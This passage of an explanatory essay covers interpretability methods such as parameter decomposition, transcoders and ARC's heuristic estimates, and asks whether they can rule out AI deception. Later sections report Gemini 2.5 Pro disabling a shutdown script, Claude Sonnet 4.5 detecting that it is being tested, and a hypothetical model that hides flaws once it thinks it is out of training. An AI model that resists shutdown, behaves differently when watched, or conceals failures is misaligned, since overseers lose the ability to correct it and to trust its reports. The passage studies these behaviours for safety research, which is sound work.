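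They then added a matrix in the middle of the network that just copies the plane, and the method split it into two parts, both active on nearly every input. This is correct, because the network copies the whole plane in one operation. The matrix can't be split into one copying part per feature, which would look sparser, because those parts don't add up to it. With three features, the part wᵢwᵢᵀ copies feature i correctly by itself, but the three parts add up to 1½ times the copying matrix. Leaving all three on while feature 1 is active would give 1.5w₁ instead of w₁. A transcoder doesn't have to add up to the original weights, so it can keep splitting the copy into narrower latents.

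### The method, step by step

Current versions of the method split each weight matrix into many rank-one parts and train them to sum to the original. Whatever the sum misses goes into a leftover matrix, which training pushes toward zero.

A second network then uses the original network's activations to predict how important each part is on each input (in a language model, at each token), as a number g between 0 and 1. Removing a part with g = 0 shouldn't change the output, while a part with g = 1 has to stay.

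Ablation tests these predictions. The training procedure multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. A part with g = 0 might vanish, stay, or shrink by half. Whatever the values of r, the network should give nearly the same output as the original.

The last term in the training loss penalizes high importance values, so a part keeps a high value only if removing it would damage the output. Without this penalty, the second network could give every part a high value and pass every test.

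The test is strict mainly because it requires that the unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Suppose part A adds 5 to an output and part B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. A weaker test that removed all the unimportant parts at once would count both as unimportant. It would also accept a giant lookup table with one invented part for each input in the dataset, where each part gives the right output only for its own input. The stricter test rejects the table because it can leave in the parts for other inputs, which would make the output wrong.

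It also rules out the "blue square" latents that sparse autoencoders tend to learn. A part for blue squares would have to read 1 from a blue square and 0 from a red square, a blue circle and a red circle, since otherwise leaving it on would disturb the computation on those inputs. No direction can do this, because a blue square and a red circle together contain the same features as a red square and a blue circle. The readings from each pair must therefore have the same sum, but the first pair would have to sum to 1 and the second to 0. Separate parts for blue, red, square and circle avoid this problem.

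Finally, explanations that pass the strict test can be combined. If one input needs one set of parts and another needs a different set, a network made of both sets should still work on both inputs. An attribution graph built from transcoder features, by contrast, is valid for only one prompt.

### From toy models to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, which was attribution-based. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate every part's influence, kept the k most influential parts, and trained them to reproduce the output. Each part was as large as the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times the memory. The method found the right answer in toy models only within a narrow range of settings, partly because researchers had to choose k in advance and because gradients often predict poorly what happens when a part is removed.

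The stochastic version fixed these problems by using rank-one parts, learned importance values and random values of r. Bushnaq and colleagues tried it on the compressed-computation network, which has 100 features and 50 neurons. It split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per feature. It split the matrix that reads from the neurons into 50 parts, which were nearly always active together and so amount to one large part. The attribution-based method had split this second matrix into 100 parts, probably because of a bad choice of k.

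This result can't show whether that network computes 100 functions, because a matrix that receives 100 sparse features in nearly separate directions can split into one part per feature regardless of what the neurons do next.

Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 Small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a whole language model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, differs from the stochastic method mainly in how it picks the ablations.

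Random ablations rarely produce the worst case. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each change an output by 0.1, half of them upward and half downward, so that their effects cancel when all are on. If we scale each part by a random amount r between 0 and 1, the error is typically about 0.3. But if we remove the 50 that push downward, the error is 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on random ablations had weaknesses of this kind. So they added an optimizer that searches for the values of r that cause the largest error, and trained the parts to keep that error small.

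The same example shows why the search needs limits. In a network that computes in superposition, inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel. An unrestricted search could break even a correct decomposition by keeping only the errors with the same sign. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the optimizer use one set of values for a whole batch of text, so that it can exploit systematic faults but not the noise on a particular input.

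Their second addition is a penalty that discourages the method from combining unrelated circuits that happen to fit into one part. In a hand-built example, 64 circuits share layers of 21 neurons, in groups of eight that use the same source or target neurons. The eight rank-one matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix, so the method's original objective doesn't favor separating them. The added penalty for each part is s × log₂(1 + s), where s is roughly the number of times the part is needed in a batch of text. One part needed eight times has a penalty of about 25, while two parts needed four times each have a combined penalty of about 19. The researchers still saw signs that some parts did two unrelated jobs, so the number of parts can be lower than the number of circuits.

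### How it compares with transcoders

The researchers allowed 38,912 parts for the model's 24 weight matrices, and training used about 10,000 of them. The model needs an average of 205 parts per token, about 2 percent of those in use. The parts in use are slightly fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, even though they also cover attention. This agrees with the early count for GPT-2 Small and gives no sign of computation near the theoretical limit.

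With every part on, the model's prediction loss is 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the important parts on, it is 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model reached losses that low after 8 to 12 percent of its training, so the important parts leave out a good deal. The adversarial results are worse. Searching for damaging ablations raises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions (0 if they are identical) to 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The decomposition therefore passes its own test only against a weak search. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a good decomposition should have, but they expect that much more is achievable.

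At first, the method seems to beat transcoders. When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, it raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active elements, under each of three ways of counting them. But the comparison was unequal, because they had trained the parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. The lead disappeared when they trained transcoders on the final output too. What remained was a difference in stability. They trained some transcoders on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Then they tested both kinds in both conditions:

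| Replacement for the MLPs | Added loss, original activations as input | Added loss, earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A replacement that did what the original MLP does would score about the same in both columns. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which lowers the loss but makes them a worse explanation of the MLP.

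The parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents. In the test, a language model was given several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and had to identify the one that doesn't. The parts did well only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

The result on feature splitting is clearer. As the researchers increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). Transcoders of every size used nearly all their latents. Of the latents in a small transcoder, 57 percent had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times larger, compared with 2.7 percent of the parts in the equivalent comparison.

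Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. Language models often have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, a part of the query matrix and a part of the key matrix together produce much of that behavior. They do this in several heads at once, so studying one head at a time would reveal only a fraction of the mechanism. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

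### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find which parts produce this, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and searched for the smallest set that preserves this one prediction, again allowing adversarial ablations of the rest. They were left with 150 parts and traced the strongest influences on "her" backward through them.

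The strongest path starts at "princess". Parts in the first layer's MLP respond to the word, and one of them is also active on female names and other words about women. An attention part in the last layer carries this information to "lost", where another part raises the probability of "her". The parts that direct the attention are active on almost every token, so the model is using a general mechanism that attends to the previous word. When the researchers removed the last part on this path from the original model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The other main path starts at "lost", where parts in the third layer's MLP detect a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

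Without adversarial ablations, the search gave a much simpler answer. It kept only six parts, which lie almost exactly on these two paths. With only those six running, the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.895, well above the original's 0.586. But when the other parts are allowed to be partly on, some combination of them lowers the probability below 0.0005. With the 150 parts, the lowest probability the search found was 0.443.

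The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out whatever normally holds back competing predictions, so they aren't how the model produces it. Many published circuits rest on the weaker test, in which researchers remove everything outside the circuit in one fixed way and check that the behavior survives. Bushnaq and colleagues think these circuits probably have the same fault. They didn't try to explain all 150 parts of their own circuit.

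### Editing a model by hand

If a part's label is correct, changing the part's weights should change the model in a predictable way. The researchers picked a part that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. To make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, they replaced the part's write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edit worked, with small effects on other text.

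The manual edit is best seen as evidence for the label, since it was no better than ordinary training at editing the model. The researchers compared it with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by learning a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers also say they chose the task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons.

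Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, made a more demanding edit. In a 12-layer model, they looked for the parts that complete the Python phrases "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Then they swapped the write directions of a numpy-specific part and a pandas-specific part. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training had not rewarded parts for being swappable. They tried this on only two pairs of parts, and short memorized phrases are easy targets.

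### An attribution graph is not a computation

Bushnaq and colleagues caution that their account of the princess prompt isn't a full explanation, even of the parts they traced. It is an attribution graph, and nobody could calculate the model's output from it without the model.

Such a graph can omit part of what a neuron computes. An example is the earlier "but not" neuron, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). The graph's attributions multiply a source's value by the slope of the target with respect to it. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the attribution of x₁ is 2 × 1 = 2 and that of x₂ is −1 × 0 = 0, so x₂ seems irrelevant. On the other three inputs the neuron is off and every attribution is 0. The graphs would therefore never show that x₂ blocks the neuron, which is half of what the neuron computes.

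A parameter decomposition contains the missing information because its parts are pieces of the network's real weights and feed into its neurons. But we still have to work out how the parts combine in those neurons. A neuron applies its nonlinearity to the sum of the parts' contributions, so we can't always work out each part's effect separately and add the results. For example, ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, while ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. If every part interacted with every other in this way, identifying the parts would help very little.

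There is some reason to expect fewer interactions, since strong ones between unrelated circuits would cause errors and training should discourage them. To check, the researchers estimated how often two parts send large signals to the same neurons on the same token. Most pairs scored low, and many of the high scores came from parts that work together or from a few parts that are almost always active. The second layer, however, had many more interactions than the others. The researchers describe the measure as crude, and it doesn't show how much the interactions affect the output.

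### Size, cost and missing mechanisms

Decomposing a model of 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, took a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on a chosen kind of text. The rest stays in the leftover matrix, which they ablate adversarially on the chosen text and leave fully on for all other text. For the same four-layer model, they chose CSS, the language that describes the appearance of web pages. This decomposition took about 7 percent as much computation as the full one and found 1,638 parts. Running on those parts alone, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on English and Python.

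This more efficient method can miss redundant mechanisms. If a model has two mechanisms that each suffice for a task, the penalty on importance favors keeping one and treating the other as removable. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two redundant ways, and the method missed many of the parts involved. There were preliminary signs of the same problem with CSS. Someone using such a method to delete dangerous knowledge from a model could therefore leave a second copy behind. Full decompositions use the same penalty, and nobody has solved the problem for them either.

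### Is there one right decomposition?

The word "mechanisms" suggests that a network has a definite set of them. To test whether the method finds such a set, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part with the most similar part in another run. The average cosine similarity between matched parts was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.13 before training. It was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders trained one layer at a time.

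Some disagreement between runs is harmless. For example, the matrix that copies a plane can be split into any two perpendicular directions, because only the sum of the two parts matters. But if this were the main cause, runs should agree much better after the researchers group parts that tend to be active together. Grouping raised the similarity of whole parts only from 0.28 to 0.32, although the researchers hadn't tuned it carefully. Low agreement is awkward for a method meant to recover a network's own mechanisms, even though high agreement among transcoders, as among autoencoders, doesn't prove that they are correct. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a space of equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one.

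### Weight parts that read and write features

If the weights allow many decompositions, activations might help to choose among them. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) train a sparse code in which each entry represents a feature of the residual stream, as in a sparse autoencoder, and also switches one rank-one part of a weight matrix on or off. The features must reconstruct the activation, and the active parts must reproduce the matrix's output. Each part is therefore paired with a feature that it reads or writes. Training uses the matrix's own output, so gradients don't have to pass back through all the later layers, which makes the method practical for larger models.

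They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. On the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20, their parts scored 0.57 on Qwen and the adversarial method's scored 0.22. When they removed the parts tied to a chosen feature, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. The designers of a competing method ran these tests, on single matrices, and the adversarial method did much better on the odd-one-out test in its own researchers' four-layer model. But these discouraging results are the only evidence so far on how it performs in models of this size.

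Transcoders are a special case of the new method. Like the new parts, a transcoder latent reads one direction, writes another and contributes only when active, so we can treat it as a weight part whose read direction is also its feature detector. In the tests, transcoders scored 0.60 on Qwen, about the same as the new parts, but 0.29 on Gemma-2-2B, where the new parts scored 0.62.

Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small to see whether the parts form circuits. They looked for a circuit that earlier researchers had found in the model's attention heads. This circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. They found parts for the known steps, including detecting the repeated name and suppressing it. Deleting one pair of parts from the weights largely removed the attention pattern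 behind the suppression step.

So the two approaches are already merging, but the combined method gives up some of the requirements that set parameter decomposition apart. Its parts don't have to add up to the original weights, and unneeded parts don't have to be removable in every combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements but dropped them because the effects on their scores were mixed or negative. Those scores measure how clear and how separate the parts are, not whether the network uses them. Without the requirements, a "blue square" part is possible again. How the part would respond to a red square no longer matters, because the code switches it off there. The code comes from the same preference for sparse descriptions that produces "blue square" latents in a sparse autoencoder.

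## Should AI safety work rely on a theory of computation?

Safety research is one of the uses for which it matters most whether a decomposition has one part for "blue square" or separate parts for "blue" and "square". Researchers want to detect dangerous reasoning, such as a plan to deceive a user, and to rule it out when it is absent. They also want to predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

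Finding a single deceptive plan in a model's activations is important, even if we understand nothing else about the model. But the claim that a model never deceives anyone covers every input, and an explanation of 95 percent of the network may miss the part that makes the claim false.

### Why testing behavior isn't enough

Developers mostly judge a model by testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so developers run more limited tests and then have to ask how well the results generalize.

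Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen tests. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, it would pass them all about 5 percent of the time, so we can be fairly confident only that the rate is lower than that. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

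Capable models often notice when a situation is artificial and may adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, which can bias a test in either direction. OpenAI found that models strongly inclined to do this respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests helped to compare models, but they poorly predicted how often any one model would misbehave.

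### Checking every feature

The most direct way to rule out a dangerous ability in a model is to list all the model's features and check that none of them provides it. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 that researchers could do this for deliberate deception. The method works only if the list is complete, the labels are right on every input, and the danger can be seen by looking at features individually.

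A complete list requires the strong feature hypothesis, because a variable that the network stores in some other way would never appear on it. It also requires a way to tell when the search is finished, and autoencoders don't provide one. Larger autoencoders keep finding more latents, and different training runs find different ones. In 2024 Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on one of its models, and its researchers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features.

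At this scale, even rare labeling mistakes add up. A check that is wrong about one feature in 100,000 is wrong about 100 features out of 10 million. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature also give little information about unusual inputs, where a safety check matters most.

Even with perfect labels for every feature, researchers would still face the harder problem of finding out how a model uses them. A model that can discuss a detective novel has to represent lying, so we should expect a "deception" feature in every capable model. The safety concern is whether the model ever uses that feature to plan its own lies. Hu and colleagues make a general distinction between representing a property and using it. They cite evidence that networks encode linguistic properties their training task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy on a property doesn't necessarily track how much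 the property matters to the network's behavior. To find out how a model uses a feature, researchers have to study the circuits that read it, which a list of labeled features leaves out.

A model may also be dangerous without having any single dangerous feature. Suppose it has one feature for "nobody will check this answer" and another for "the user hopes the answer is yes". Both are useful, and harmless on their own. But if a neuron combines them, it can make a false "yes" more likely when both are active, even though nobody would flag either feature.

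A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes an extreme version of this mistake. Deception comes from the way neurons interact, so no single neuron can be deceptive, and someone who examines a model one neuron at a time will approve every neuron and then the whole model. Deception also comes from the way features interact, and 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs.

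### What a theory of circuits could add

A theory could give the search for circuits a stopping point. The weights of a network's circuits have to fit into the network's own weights, which limits how many circuits it can contain, whereas the number of autoencoder latents has no such limit. The capacity bounds are too loose to be a practical guide, but researchers can check whether the parts of a decomposition add up to the original weight matrices and measure what is left over if they don't. The number of parts may also level off, as it did in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, though this doesn't guarantee that the parts are the right ones.

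A theory could also support predictions about situations that never occur in the data. Suppose t is 1 when a model notices a flaw in its own work, and s is 1 when it believes it is in training. We want it to report every flaw, so its decision to report should equal t. But suppose the circuit computes

ReLU(t + s − 1)

During training s is always 1, so the circuit outputs t and the model reports every flaw. After release s is 0, so the circuit outputs 0 whatever t is, and the model reports nothing. A latent for s wouldn't help an autoencoder reconstruct activations from the training period, because s never changes. But the network's weights include the connection from s, and anyone who understood that connection could predict the failure without seeing it happen.

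A theory of computation would also make edits more predictable. Vigouroux and Sharkey could swap a model's completions for numpy and pandas because they had found the parts responsible. If circuits share neurons, editing one also disturbs others, and the theory gives an estimate of how much. In the network with 557 circuits, one active circuit causes a typical error of 0.06 in each of the others. An edit that doubled its output would raise that error to about 0.13.

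A theory of computation would help safety work most by giving grounds for saying that a mechanism is absent. An incomplete list of features can't do this, because it may be missing the dangerous one. A decomposition could, if its parts add up to the whole network and the output on a given set of inputs stays the same however we ablate the parts that seem unimportant there. No other mechanism could then matter on those inputs. Current decompositions fall far short of this standard, because a long enough search still finds ablations that damage the output, and a redundant copy of a mechanism can go unnoticed.

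There may also be a limit in principle to what we can learn from a network's weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The ARC researcher points out that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes to follow the whole training process instead and record each new structure as it forms. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble its results, so typical networks may be easier to read than the worst case. But a check that has to work even when a model tries to hide something can't rely on that.

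### Estimating rare failures from the weights

ARC also wants to explain networks from their weights, but it doesn't need the explanation to be human-readable. It wants to calculate estimates from the weights, such as the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe. The argument behind such a calculation, called a heuristic explanation, justifies the estimate without proving it. We can judge an explanation by how accurate its estimates are.

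Unlike testing, a calculation of this kind must never assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The ARC researcher illustrates this rule with a problem about prime factors. Each whole number below 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average score.

Suppose we check 1,000 of a billion numbers and their scores add up to 40. A sampler assumes the unchecked numbers are similar, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. The heuristic estimate treats each unchecked number as a coin flip that contributes zero on average, because we have no reason to expect more of one score than the other. It therefore divides 40 by a billion, which gives about 0.00000004. If the scores do behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 in size, so the sampler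 is off by about 0.04 and the heuristic estimate by about 0.00003, which is more than a thousand times less.

The heuristic estimate would be badly wrong if the scores had a hidden pattern. ARC holds that such a pattern would have a reason, which someone could add to the calculation.

The same approach works for a simple neuron. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also normal, with a standard deviation of 5. The average output of ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) is therefore 5 × 0.399, or about 1.99. Estimating it by averaging the neuron's outputs on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.29.

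In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers are no longer normally distributed. ARC's method describes each layer's distribution with numbers called cumulants, beginning with the averages and variances, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) showed in theory and in experiments that ARC's estimates for wide networks with random weights take substantially less computation than sampling.

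ARC conjectures that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some calculation of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. It calls this the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reorganized its work in 2025 around the goal of finding such calculations. The published summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

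A theory of computation is attractive for safety because it could let developers estimate, by calculation, the probability of a failure that has never occurred. A tester would need about a million tries to see a one-in-a-million failure once. With such an estimate, developers could train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe was acceptably small.

Most of this plan doesn't exist yet. Trained networks are harder to handle than random ones because they have structure that makes their behavior depart from the coin-flip assumption. ARC hopes to detect that structure during training and supply it to the calculation as advice. But the ARC researcher writes that the organization doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Work on a related idea, detecting when a model performs well for the wrong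 reasons, is on hold because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic doubts that an explanation of a model would reveal scheming, where the model behaves well in order to gain power later. A scheming model can perform in training exactly like an honest one, so an explanation of its performance doesn't need to include its motive. The explanation would have to devote some of its limited capacity to the scheming but none to the many other things that don't affect performance, and the critic saw no rule that would achieve this. A researcher who had rejoined ARC replied that ARC's answers to most of these questions became much clearer between 2025 and 2026.

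In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation. He thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the network. He sees about a 10 percent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still prefers this work to most alternatives because he estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will stop working before then, meaning that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

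### Do real networks fit the theory?

The theory of computation in superposition mostly describes independent circuits that handle on-or-off values, with only a few circuits active at a time. Its capacity formulas apply to extremely wide networks, and at ordinary sizes they can overestimate capacity by a factor of a hundred or more. A safety argument that applied such a formula to a real model would therefore be weak.

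But the safety uses described above depend little on the exact formulas. The counting argument limiting the number of circuits holds for any method of computing, and parameter decomposition works on continuous as well as logical values. The DeepMind interpretability team, which is skeptical of full reverse engineering, lists computational superposition among the few topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures.

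I think the sparsity assumption is the most worrying one, because an attacker can choose inputs that violate it. With 50 features active in a layer of 10,000 neurons, their combined interference with another feature is typically about 0.07, but on the worst input it is 0.5, enough to make an inactive feature look active. An attacker could in principle switch on a circuit through interference alone, and the labels of the features involved would not predict this. Researchers don't yet know how far real attacks on language models work this way, but the theory at least gives them a specific mechanism to look for.

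Networks may also compute with structures that are neither separate features nor separate circuits. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its character count as a position on a curve, and the tacit knowledge that Smith describes might not be located in any particular part of the network. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis to test. They describe a study of the brain's prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode a task's variables from the activity of many neurons after excluding the neurons that responded to those variables individually. In language models, a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model size while the components that carry it out change.

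Parameter decomposition can handle some of these structures. It treated the copying of a whole plane as one operation, and the rotation that lines up two curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku could similarly be simpler to describe in the weights than as a list of features. It would help much less with a behavior that arises from thousands of parts together. If ARC's calculations worked, they would do better there, because they don't require a person to read the parts.

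### Weights don't say what their inputs mean

In the example of the model that reports flaws, researchers can tell from the weights that reporting depends on s, but not that s stands for being in training. To learn what s stands for, they have to trace it back to the words that produce it or look at the texts on which it changes. An analysis of the weights therefore still needs data.

Other facts are not in the weights at all. The ARC researcher gives the example of how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. He sees no problem in learning such facts from samples, because training has optimized the model to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized the outside world that way. So we can sample the inputs as long as we analyze the model itself from its weights.

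For example, suppose we know from a model's weights that it fails whenever some quantity x is greater than 4. We also know that x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but we don't know its average, which happens to be 0. The model then fails on about 3 inputs in 100,000, so if we test it on 100 inputs, we will almost certainly see no failures. But we can measure x on those inputs and estimate its average to within about 0.1, which gives an estimated failure rate of 2 to 5 in 100,000.

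The estimate depends on x being normally distributed. It would be far too low if extreme values were more common, and the inputs to a real chatbot don't follow such a simple distribution. ARC has spent very little time on this problem so far.

### More than one explanation may fit

The two circuits in the flaw-reporting example, which compute t and ReLU(t + s − 1), give the same outputs on every training input. An explanation can therefore fit all the training data and still be wrong about what the model will do after release.

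The problem gets worse if researchers can freely choose how to translate a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues which suggests that, with enough freedom in the translation, a network implements any suitable algorithm. The paper treats this as a fairly minor concern. It argues that such a translation is probably all we could demand if we want to explain only one precisely defined behavior of one system, and that a good explanation should suit the aims of the people who use it.

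Safety researchers aim to predict behavior in new situations, so only some of these explanations are good enough for them. Hu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from neuroscience. When researchers temporarily silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds immediately stop singing properly, which suggests that the region produces the song. But when researchers permanently destroy the region, the birds recover. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits. Ablating part of a neural network can likewise disrupt other parts and mislead researchers about what the ablated part does.

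Their remedy is to look for interventions whose results would differ under the rival explanations. Mice prepare a movement with activity in both halves of the brain, which might mean that each half works alone, that they back each other up, or that each needs the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

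A theory helps with this step because we can use it to predict which interventions should make a difference. In the flaw-reporting example, setting s to 0 answers the question immediately, but we would only think to try it if we already suspected that s was there.

### The case for partial tools

Another objection is that this work will take too long, even if most of the case for it is right. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse engineering of neural networks because the goal still seemed far out of reach and highly capable AI might arrive soon. Neel Nanda, a member of the team and one of the field's founders, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

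The team recommends starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a proxy task (a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress on the problem), and trying the simplest methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish its math problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt said clearly that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team never had to look at its activations.

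They reached this view partly through their own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of latents. In hindsight, they didn't know how much a somewhat smaller error mattered, and they learned much more from practical tests.

Several commenters objected that research aimed at quick, measurable results misses the largest discoveries. One noted that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people expect such steps to reduce the risk from AI substantially. The DeepMind team agreed that some of the field should do open-ended science, but thought that too many researchers already prefer it.

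Proxy tasks can also be misleading, and a later critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, raises this problem. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now". It will do very well on a test full of such admissions and fail on a model that deceives strategically.

The deeper limitation is that a partial tool can find problems but can't show that it has found them all. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from incomplete understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Progress on proxy tasks therefore answers the objection about speed but doesn't bring researchers closer to ruling out dangerous reasoning.

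### What partial tools have achieved

The best-known success involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in its activations that represents awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent.

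This is strong evidence that partial understanding can help, because the ordinary tests had stopped working and nobody needed a complete account of the model to repair them. The rise in the rate is more certain than the 8 percent figure. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness, so the figure may be too low, and changing the activations may have altered the behavior in other ways.

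This result is weaker evidence for features from sparse autoencoders, because they did no better in it than a plain steering vector, a direction that researchers find by comparing activations on two sets of examples. The DeepMind team expected probes that read a few autoencoder latents to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, which read the raw activations, but found that this was mostly false. The team also found that autoencoders did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge.

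Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. They revealed that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing, and they helped to show that models plan ahead. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Autoencoders proved useful for extracting the goal. The DeepMind team concludes that autoencoders are powerful for discovery, but that someone who already knows which concept to study should collect examples of it instead. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority because the results didn't justify the work going into them.

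*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) is less encouraging about prediction. The researchers built a system that finds unexpected behavior in language models and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt. If a model gave strange advice because the user had mentioned being a doctor, for example, removing that detail should change the answer. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of such experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The activations may still contain useful information, but these tools didn't help with the kind of prediction that safety work needs.

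Developers nevertheless use interpretability when they decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Anthropic used it, along with simulated scenarios, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives four arguments that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and one of them rests on such an assessment. The other three concern its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and how it trained the models the report covers.

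The evaluation organization METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

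METR was judging all the evidence, and interpretability is only part of it. But its reasoning shows that developers will need direct evidence that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, because arguments from limited capabilities get weaker with every new model. Neither features nor probes have been able to provide that evidence.
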